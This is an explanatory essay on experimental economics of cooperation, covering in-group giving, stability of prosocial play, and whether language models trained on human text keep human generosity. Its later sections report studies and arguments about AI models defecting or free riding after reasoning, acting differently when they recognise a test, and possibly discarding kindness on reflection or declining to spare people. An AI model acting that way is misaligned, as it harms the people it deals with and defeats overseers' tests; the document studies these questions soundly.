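The table shows how much people gave or entrusted to each kind of partner, as a share of the money they had.

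| Experiment | Own group | Other group | Other group's share as a proportion of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mifune and colleagues, dictators who saw painted eyes | 39% | 33% | 85% |
| *Playing nice in the sandbox*, investment game | 57% | 46% | 79% |
| Romano and colleagues, 42 nations | about 47% | about 39% | about 84% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes choices varied as much as they did in the pilot study, and its second figure includes partners of unstated nationality. The dictators in the first row had to give at least 100 of their 900 yen, which makes them look more generous. Even so, 18 of the 42 who faced an outsider split the money equally. The outsider did not know which group the dictator belonged to, so the dictator could neither earn credit with her own group nor damage its reputation.

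On these figures, outsiders get around four fifths of what fellow members get. If people gave only from an internalised duty to their own group, or from a habit that only a shared group could trigger, outsiders should have received next to nothing. Most of the motive behind anonymous giving, whatever it is, therefore extends beyond people's own group. It may not extend to everyone, since admirers of Klee and of Kandinsky at one Japanese university still have the university in common, and giving imaginary money to a foreigner costs nothing.

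The larger gap in the Western Highlands may reflect how players regard insiders more than how they regard outsiders. A compatriot in an online study is one of millions of strangers, and people gave compatriots only a little more than they gave foreigners. A fellow Ngenika belongs to the community where the player lives, so the player has more reason to care about him and to expect him to return the favour one day.

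## Whether the same people cooperate across games and years

Even within one village or university, some people give a stranger half their money and others give nothing. If the same people are generous in every game, and still are years later, they probably have a lasting motive of their own, as the fairness view supposes. If people share in one game and free ride in the next, they are more likely reacting to cues in the set-up.

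A correlation between two sessions measures whether people keep their places in the ranking from selfish to generous, not whether they give the same amount. If everyone gave half as much in the second session, the correlation could still be perfect.

### The cooperative phenotype

In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand gathered game decisions from more than 1,400 people and found that those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and that decisions made an average of 124 days apart were also correlated. They called this general readiness to pay a cost to benefit others the **cooperative phenotype**.

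In the main part of the study, 576 people each made one decision as a dictator, a trustor, a trustee and a contributor to a public good, and also played several games in which they could punish. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in the others, and people who punished in one tended to punish in others, but cooperation and punishment were not correlated with each other. Like the earlier ultimatum experiments by Toshio Yamagishi's group, this is evidence against strong reciprocity being a single trait.

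People who play several games in one sitting may look more consistent than they are, because they remember what they just did. In *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013) had the same people play two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a faith game, with several months between games. Their behavior was still strongly consistent.

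The longest follow-up comes from rural Vietnam, where Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Pham Khanh Nam studied the same villagers at four points between 2005 and 2011. The villagers contributed money and labour to a real bridge and money in a public goods game, and their contributions were positively correlated over the six years.

### A formula that fits the group but not the person

If people have a stable dislike of inequality, their choices in one game should predict their choices in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each student played four games once and learned the results only at the end. The analysis covers the 61 students whose choices were orderly enough to assign them values of *a* (dislike of being behind) and *b* (dislike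 of being ahead) in the Fehr-Schmidt formula.

Each student's *a* came from the lowest offer she would accept in an ultimatum game. Her *b* came from a modified dictator game, in which she chose either £20 for herself and nothing for the other player or £*x* each. She is indifferent when 20 − 20*b* = *x*, so a student who starts choosing the equal split at £11 has a *b* of 0.45.

Blanco and her co-authors then used these values to predict choices in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each, while a lone defector got £17 and a lone cooperator £7. If the first mover cooperates, cooperating is worth 14 to the second mover and defecting is worth 17 − 10*b*, so she should cooperate if *b* is above 0.3, as it was for 41 of the 61 students. A first mover who knows this can expect her cooperation to be returned about two-thirds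 of the time, and should cooperate if her own *a* is below 0.52.

| | Formula predicts cooperation | Actually cooperated | Cooperated, of those predicted to | Cooperated, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First movers | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Second movers, after cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

The formula's prediction of how many first movers would cooperate is not significantly different from the actual number, but it is no help in identifying which ones did. For second movers, it identifies the cooperators somewhat better but greatly overestimates how many there are. The average student looked much as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, so an experiment that compared only averages would have seemed to support the formula.

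The students' choices were correlated across games. The strongest links involved the second mover's reply to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which correlated at 0.34 with generosity in the dictator game, 0.41 with public goods contributions and 0.49 with ultimatum offers. Nine students cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma, offered an equal split in the ultimatum game and contributed at least half their money to the public good. Eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suggest that both groups recognised the same norm, which the first followed and the second broke.

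The other 41 students were less consistent. A student's aversion to being treated unfairly (*a*) was also unrelated to their aversion to treating others unfairly (*b*), with a correlation of −0.03.

Even one kind of behaviour can vary with how the choice is presented. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, had people respond to others' contributions in a public goods game and in a simpler two-choice dilemma with equivalent incentives. A person's average willingness to match others carried over from one task to the other, but 28% of individual responses clearly reversed. We would expect this if people's responses depend on both a general leaning and the details of each task.

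### Personality, types and twins

Psychologists often measure **social value orientation**, how much weight people give to others' outcomes, by having them choose repeatedly between ways of dividing money or points with a stranger. The answers are used to classify people as altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. The test resembles a series of dictator games, so it correlates with generous play partly because people answer similar questions similarly.

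In 2020, Isabel Thielmann, Giuliana Spadaro and Daniel Balliet combined 770 studies of personality and economic games. Across 51 traits, correlations with generous play ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even the best predictor accounts for about 7% of the differences in how generously people played.

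Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, had people play many two-person games with varying payoffs and sorted them by their choices. Most fell into a few types, which the researchers called envious, optimist, pessimist and trustful. Optimists go for the highest payoff they could get, and pessimists choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These two types differ in how they deal with uncertainty about a partner, but not necessarily in how much they care about the partner, so a consistent style of play does not necessarily reflect a moral disposition.

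Twin studies estimate how much of such differences is genetic. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers estimate heritability by doubling the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins' gifts correlate at 0.3 and fraternal twins' at 0.2, for example, heritability is 20%. David Cesarini and his colleagues estimated that the heritability of giving among Swedish twins was about 20%. In an earlier experiment with Björn Wallace, he attributed more than 40% of the variation in rejecting ultimatum offers to genes.

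Heritability isn't evidence for any particular motive for cooperating, because almost every psychological trait is partly heritable, including the ability to work out a payoff formula. Even if confusion explained all cooperation, cooperation would probably still run in families.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

If generous players have internalised a concern for others, they should also be more helpful outside the laboratory. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested this with 363 people in London, who played seven one-shot games. At a later session they received £30 in notes and coins, and on the way out each met one of five staged situations. A man asked some of them for help with boxes (88% agreed) and others to lend him a phone (70%). The rest were asked to donate to a children's charity (58% gave), an environmental charity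 (33%) or the laboratory's own research (50%).

Most of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, so these people had a consistent way of playing. But only one of the 48 correlations between a game decision and behaviour outside the games was significant, and chance alone should produce two or three. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, too few to detect a weak link reliably. Even so, by a rough calculation, if every true correlation were 0.14, about eight would have been significant.

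That figure of 0.14 is the average correlation in a 2019 meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, as reported in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). About 40% of the correlations in the meta-analysis were significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that people's behavior in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in their conduct elsewhere.

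Researchers have also been free to choose which real behaviours to compare with the games, and earlier choices included shrimp fishing and beer drinking. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can explain a missing correlation by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and can always think of an analogy to explain a correlation they do find. The paper reviews 52 papers from leading economics journals, 34 of which named real situations that the games should help explain. The most common category, social and household life, appeared in only a third of those 34.

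### Why single choices predict badly

A person's decision to give to a charity collector depends on whether she is in a hurry, what she has in her pocket and how the collector asks, as well as on how generous she is. One choice in a game is also a noisy measure. If two traits have a true correlation of *t*, the correlation between two measurements of them will be about

*t* × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the measurements' reliabilities, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, one game decision has a reliability of 0.3 and one act of helping has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation will be about 0.12. Averaging seven games and fourteen acts raises the reliabilities to 0.75 and 0.78 (if *k* repeats each have reliability *r*, their average has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)). The same trait then produces a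 correlation of 0.38.

Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but averaging over more acts and more rounds made the predictions much better.

A game also predicts behaviour better when it resembles that behaviour. Wang and Navarro-Martinez altered the dictator game step by step, giving it a recipient in real need and having dictators earn their money and decide face to face. These changes greatly strengthened its correlation with donations to a charity collector whom participants later met on campus, but not its correlation with whether they followed an emailed link about volunteering. The altered game may therefore have measured how people respond to being asked for money in person, which is more like a reaction to a cue than a general concern for others.

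### What else could be stable

A high correlation between people's choices in two public goods games isn't evidence against confusion or beliefs about others as explanations for cooperation, because both can persist. Someone who misreads the game today may well misread it in six months, and someone who thinks most people are decent will keep expecting cooperation and keep cooperating for that reason.

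Some people were conditional cooperators with both humans and computers. Concern for their partners can't have been why they contributed when playing with computers, so consistent behavior can be misleading about people's motives.

Beliefs probably explain some of the consistency at Royal Holloway. Students who returned cooperation as second movers were also more likely to cooperate as first movers, with a correlation of 0.43, which inequality aversion can't explain. In a follow-up that asked students what they expected others to do, Blanco and colleagues traced the link mainly to people's tendency to expect others to behave as they do.

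Correlations with the dictator game are more informative, because neither a dictator nor a second mover has to guess what a partner will do. Beliefs about partners therefore can't easily explain the correlation of 0.34 between dictators' and second movers' choices, and confusion is an unlikely cause. The dictator game had a correlation of only 0.13 with public goods contributions, which both beliefs and confusion could affect.

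Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, compared how much 278 participants gave in a dictator game with how they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, and the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. The benefit of cooperating ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost. At 1.5, where a selfish player should always defect, people who gave more as dictators cooperated more. At the higher ratios, where cooperation could pay, giving didn't predict cooperation. A motive to help others should produce this pattern, since selfish people also have reason to cooperate when it pays. But the result depends on one version of the game, with 72 players.

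These designs don't rule out habit, or a lasting tendency to do what an experimenter seems to want. In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (2018), McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues looked for a motive that also shows outside the laboratory. They had 276 people in Miami make six decisions each as dictator, trustor and trustee, and extracted a factor common to the three roles. They compared it with participants' descriptions of themselves and with ratings by friends and relatives. Two hundred participants came back at least a week later to play again.

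| Correlation with the shared factor | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, own report | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, friends and relatives | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, own report | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, friends and relatives | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, own report | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, friends and relatives | 0.33 | 0.24 |

People were very consistent across the six rounds of each game, so measurement error within a session can't explain these low correlations. Most of what the games had in common therefore seems to be specific to games. By the second session, only the last correlation in the table was statistically significant, though some of the declines are small enough to be due to chance.

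Generosity also fell, which fits the group's finding that experience reduces cooperation only where cooperating can't earn the player money. Dictators gave 36% in the first session and 29% in the second, trustees returned 42% and then 36%, and donations to charity fell from 54% of earnings to 38%. Trustors, who might gain by sending money, sent about half in both sessions. The second-session averages cover fewer people. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that experience changes which traits the games measure.

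The link with trustworthiness is harder to explain by habit alone. People whose friends and relatives rated them as trustworthy were still somewhat more generous to strangers after a session's experience. The raters had not seen the games and were describing how these people treated those they knew. Such a reputation might come from a habit of repaying people who can retaliate, but if so, the habit still affected how they treated people who couldn't, even after that experience.

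## Whether an AI that learned from humans would keep the disposition

The people in Miami whose friends rated them as trustworthy brought that trait into the laboratory, whether it came from their genes, their upbringing or years of dealing with other people. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, has no genes or upbringing and learns instead from an enormous amount of text that people wrote.

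Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First they train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, so that it learns to continue almost any kind of text. Then they train it by reward, making it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or automatic checks score highly. People tend to prefer helpful and considerate answers, while automatic checks test things like whether a mathematical solution is correct. The first stage could pass on human cooperativeness, and the second could strengthen or remove it.

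An AI can't share the origin of human cooperation, but it may still acquire the motive. What it would acquire depends on why people cooperate.

### What each explanation implies

If people share because they value fairness for its own sake, their writing is full of that value. They complain about greedy colleagues, apologise for taking too much and advise each other to split the bill. A model that predicts this text well has learned what a fair-minded person would say next, but it has also learned what swindlers and misers would say, because they appear in the same text. Text alone therefore teaches it to act like either kind of person, and the reward stage of training or the wording of a request determines which one it imitates.

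The model may also have learned to talk about sharing without learning the motive to share. It would then recommend sharing when asked and ignore the matter otherwise. If it had learned the motive, it would leave a stranger his share even when it was moving money for some other purpose and nobody had mentioned fairness.

Henrich and his colleagues might add that children learn norms among people who shame and punish those who break them, while an AI learns the norms without that enforcement. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes AI systems as unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures.

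A learned habit would be easier to remove. Peysakhovich and Rand needed less than 20 minutes of rewarding or punishing cooperation to change how much people gave to strangers, and training by reward is a much longer version of the same treatment. If developers reward a model for winning negotiations or making money at others' expense, the habit should weaken, and if they reward considerate answers, it should grow stronger. But developers normally stop training a model before they release it, so its habits can't wear off with experience, as those of McAuliffe's participants apparently did. A released model that had been exploited by a thousand strangers would be just as ready to cooperate with the next one, unless it kept a record of those encounters or developers trained it further on them.

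Confusion about the payoffs should disappear in a better reasoner. If confusion explained all human cooperation, a model that could work out the payoffs of a public goods game would contribute nothing. Any contribution it still made would need another explanation.

A model trained on people's ratings learns to produce what the raters want, much as a guilt-averse trustee gives his partner what he thinks she expects. Such a model might treat people well when they expected it and neglect anyone who, like the man on the phone in Las Vegas, didn't know there was anything to give.

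### The inequality for an AI that is nearly certain

The theory of misplaced reciprocity makes the most definite prediction, which is that an AI that chose the higher expected payoff in each encounter would lose most of the generosity the theory ascribes to people. In the earlier ten-round example, cheating a lasting partner meant losing 17 and helping a passing stranger meant losing 1, so a 16% chance of a lasting relationship was enough to justify cooperating. If an AI put that chance at only 1%, its expected gain from cooperating would be 0.01 × 17 = 0.17 and its expected loss would be 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so it should defect.

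As with people, a 1% chance would be enough if relationships lasted more than about 50 rounds. The longest games that Delton and colleagues simulated averaged 100 rounds.

An AI may also have good reason to be less than 99% sure that an encounter is anonymous and one-shot. Delton and colleagues point out that a meeting becomes one-shot only in retrospect, when something such as a death rules out another meeting. They expect the same logic to apply to judgements about whether anyone is watching. Developers may keep records of what an AI does, and the AI can't easily tell a real stranger from a test. But an AI that cooperated only because of such doubts would stop cooperating once it was sure.

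The main reply is that an AI need not make the calculation. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have given people motives that cause generosity "even in the absence of any apparent potential for gain". A system that imitated such people would copy their generosity without the calculation behind it, because that calculation took place through natural selection and people don't write it down.

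This reply works if the human disposition is a motive. If it is a reluctance to believe that one will never meet a partner again, as in the second set of Delton's simulations, an AI that judged the evidence better would not make that mistake and so would not be generous.

A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* traces human niceness partly to repeated games and to neighbours tending to inherit the same strategies, which meant that cooperators often met other cooperators. He thinks neither cause carries over well to a powerful AI, which would have little reason to expect its choices to match ours. That is a good argument against expecting niceness to arise in an AI the way it arose in humans, but an AI could still copy it from humans.

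### Whether copied kindness would survive reflection

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects human-like kindness to be hard to reproduce and easy to lose. In *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022), he argues that kindness spread because it helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making alliances easier. An AI could win allies by other means, such as a record of honesty or a mind that others can inspect.

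Human kindness also has many particulars, such as how far people adopt each other's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares thinks that a mind with very different particulars would not be kind in any sense we would recognise. People may feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use for themselves, so that imagining someone's pain hurts. An AI built differently might lack empathy.

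These arguments are strongest against an AI that develops kindness from scratch because it is rewarded for getting along with others. They are weaker against a language model, since human writing records many of the particulars. Soares also makes an argument that applies to both. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends unkind things when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It notices the conflict, decides that the game theory is right, and replaces its kindness with other tools that do the same job.

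A reviewer of work on **shard theory**, which holds that values form during a lifetime of learning, replied to Soares's essay. He argues that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of doing so, will avoid changes it can foresee would remove its altruism. He and Soares seem to differ mainly over timing, as Soares worries about an AI that starts to examine itself while its kindness is still partial. The reviewer agrees that making a value permanent is probably difficult. Another commenter thinks niceness is better described as "contingent" than "unnatural", because it occurs often in nature.

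Soares's related essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, compares an AI's goodness to people's interest in reproducing. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they regularly give up descendants for other things they value. He argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value having descendants, the future would not be particularly good.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, the main developers of shard theory, draw a more hopeful lesson from the human case. People are the best example we have of a learning process that produced minds that care about others, so Turner and Pope think researchers should study how an individual comes to care. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that evolution tells us little about AI training, which is more like learning within a lifetime. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's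 abilities suddenly outrun its good behaviour.) The objection that AIs won't face our ancestors' evolutionary pressures is also weak, since engineers built aircraft without breeding them for flight. But the engineers needed to understand lift, and nobody understands human kindness as well.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, is developing. In this theory, one part of the brain learns from experience, and another, mostly hardwired part sets the goals and rewards that guide the learning. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, proposes that one of these hardwired rewards, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people care about others' approval. He thinks it explains why people assume that kindness is natural and that treating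 others like machines to be exploited is a strange exception.

If so, the drive could explain private generosity. Byrnes thinks that people's social rewards depend on what they are thinking, so a person can feel proud of a gift that nobody saw. A model rewarded only for its answers gets no reward for being the sort of system people would approve of if they knew everything. A reader of Byrnes suggests, in *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for in the first place*, that the drive evolved because human life is one long repeated game in which reputation matters most. On that account, Approval Reward evolved through reciprocity, but people hold it as a motive for its own sake.

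Byrnes has since written *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, about how to use something like these instincts in an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that could do most things people can. He doesn't claim this would definitely work. In his reply to Soares, he rejected copying human drives exactly, partly because they may depend on having a human body and growing up in a human family. People also tend to be kinder to their own group, and an AI with the same tendency might count other AIs as its group.

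The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, as humans are somewhat nice to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose an AI values a gain to a human at a fraction *w* of an equal gain to its own aims. It will give up *c* to provide a human with a benefit of *b* whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *w* is 0.001, it helps whenever it gives up less than a thousandth of what the human gains. For a very powerful AI, sparing people might require giving up that little.

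The same AI would look completely selfish in a dictator game, where giving a dollar costs a dollar, so it would give only if *w* were above 1. The games can't measure the slight kindness Christiano has in mind, so a selfish result would not refute him. His comparison with animals is less comforting than it sounds, because people who are fond of animals also farm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, has since argued that a superintelligence would not leave Earth even a little sunlight.

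### What models give, and what people say is fair

Language models usually give more in the dictator game than the human average of 28%. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using ten neutral wordings of the dictator's task and running each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, and otherwise tended to give away more than half. A version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the exception and kept more for itself.

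*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) builds on norm experiments in which people usually rate an equal split as the most appropriate choice in a dictator game. Most people give less than that. The models' choices are therefore closer to what people say a dictator should do than to what dictators actually do. We would expect this if the models had copied how people talk, or if raters had rewarded them for answers that sound fair.

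Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate 11 ways of dividing £10, and told half of them that a language model was deciding on a person's behalf. Participants rated the model's offers as less appropriate than a person's, although the most common answers were the same. A model that divided money as the average person does would therefore be criticized more than that person.

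Small changes in wording greatly changed how much some models gave. In the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a slightly smaller share. Lengthy standing instructions, of the kind companies attach to their chatbots, made several models more generous. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models stayed close to an equal split. Stable answers are better evidence of a settled disposition than erratic ones, but a model that always repeats a stock answer would also be stable.

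### The mechanism behind the giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model for the source of its generosity. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, and a tool that breaks the activity inside it into millions of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They proceeded in four steps:

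1. They gave the model $100 to divide and told it that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The instructions differed only in that word.
2. They picked out 2,048 features whose activity differed most consistently between the two versions.
3. They ran the model with one instruction while giving some of these features the values they had under the other.
4. They combined the differences into a single adjustment, applied it when the instructions mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness, and tried it in other games.

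The model gave 49.1% when told it was generous, 22.1% when told it was selfish and 46.4% when told neither. Changing features could therefore affect giving most when the model had one of the two labels. In the generous version, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues switched the features most active on problems requiring several steps of reasoning, but by only one point when they switched those most active on simpler judgements.

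The adjustment also worked outside the dictator game. As a trustor, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when adjusted towards generosity and 2.8% when adjusted towards selfishness. The adjustments made almost no difference to its answers on three short arithmetic puzzles, so they were not simply pushing every number up or down.

These results suggest that the model hadn't merely memorised an answer to the dictator game, since the same internal features affect what it does in several games. But the features come from comparing two characters, and the model can play both. The evidence suggests that it normally plays something close to the generous one, which is different from having a concern for others that would persist whichever character it was asked to play. A person can also play a selfish character when told to, but she would have to give up her own money to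 show that she didn't mean it.

The model's unadjusted choices were also hard to reconcile. It gave away nearly half its money as a dictator but sent only a sixth as a trustor, although the trustor's transfer is multiplied and some of it may come back. Cox's students sent more when they could get something back. A player who cared about her partner's income should send at least as much in the trust game, unless she strongly disliked the risk of ending up behind. The wording of a dictator game may simply prompt the model to split the money equally.

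### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) partially tests Soares's worry about abstract game theory. Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a public goods game in a group of four, where it could contribute all of its 100 points or none. They doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four players, so each contribution left the contributor 50 points worse off and gave the other three 50 each.

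GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its rate of contributing dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one trial, the last of the five steps the model wrote was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions hadn't told it to be self-interested.

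They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times.

| Model | Average gift as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
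| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less cooperative in every pair. Li and Shirado compare this with the human pattern that Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012. That pattern did not hold up when other laboratories tested it, so the models' behavior is closer to what the hypothesis predicts for people than to what people did in the later tests.

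Confusion can explain part of the drop, since working through the payoffs shows that keeping the points yields more. It can't explain why Claude still contributed 93% of the time when it reasoned at length. Which company trained the model mattered at least as much as reasoning did. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% of prisoner's dilemmas without extended reasoning, while Claude cooperated in 96% with it. If both models learned from broadly similar human text, most of the difference must come from what their developers did afterwards.

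Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes models spontaneously generous, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker. A simpler possibility is that developers reward reasoning models for finding the correct answer, and the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model may treat the game as an exercise, just as a student who would gladly help a stranger still writes "defect" in an exam.

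DeepSeek-R1's choices are hard to explain by a steady concern for others. Using the weight *w* from Christiano's case, giving in the dictator game requires a *w* above 1. Cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma, where giving up 100 points gives the other player 200, requires only 0.5, and contributing to the public good requires about 0.33. Yet R1 gave away over a quarter of its points in the dictator game and nothing in the other two. A player who disliked inequality and expected the others to keep their points might do this, because the dictator's partner started with no points, while everyone in the other two games started with 100.

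But R1's gifts varied very little, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points around an average of 27.6%. Human dictators average almost the same amount, but most of them give either nothing or half. A model that had learned the published average and repeated it would produce R1's pattern. o1's results look more like those of individual people, because it gave nothing 16% of the time, and its average of 42% implies that it gave about half otherwise.

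The models also reproduced people's generosity more than their resentment. As responders in the ultimatum game, five of the six OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models would accept about 10% of the money or less, while R1 required 22%. Many people refuse less than 30%. GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else in 98% of trials, but did so in only 13% when a partner had failed to return GPT-4o's generosity. People in the experiments by Krasnow and colleagues used punishment mainly to get better treatment for themselves. GPT-4o behaved more like an assistant with no interests of its own, which is one of the explanations Einwiller and colleagues offer for the equal splits.

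In another experiment, groups of four models played ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures seem to count only the gain from cooperating, which could not exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, as conditional cooperators would. So a model can become less cooperative within a single encounter even after its training has finished, though it would start the next one as generous as before.

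The prompts described "future interaction" as uncertain, so the game was not strictly one-shot. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a one-in-nine chance of a ten-round relationship with a tit-for-tat partner. GPT-4o's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it would be generous with no prospect of future interaction, and R1's constant defection was not obviously the selfish choice.

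### What a model has to lose

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but they would still have nothing at stake in a game like this. A student who gives away $3 of her $10 has less to spend, whereas a model has no use for its points. Because a model loses nothing by giving, experimenters can't find out whether it would stay generous if giving meant a larger loss.

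Researchers could give an AI a job with a limited budget and let it spend part of that budget on a stranger's problem, so that helping would leave less for the job. But the loss would fall on the person who assigned the job, and a loyal assistant might refuse for the same reason that an honest accountant doesn't give her client's money to charity.

Another problem is that the text models learn from includes papers about these games, with the usual results and the explanation that a selfish dictator gives nothing. A model that recognises the game can answer from these papers, which is partly why Li and Shirado did not tell their models the number of rounds. Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise that they are being tested.

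Researchers faced a similar difficulty with people and got around it by leaving envelopes in mailboxes and wallets on counters. An equivalent for an AI would be an ordinary assignment, such as sorting out a company's accounts, in which it comes across money belonging to a stranger who isn't mentioned in its instructions.
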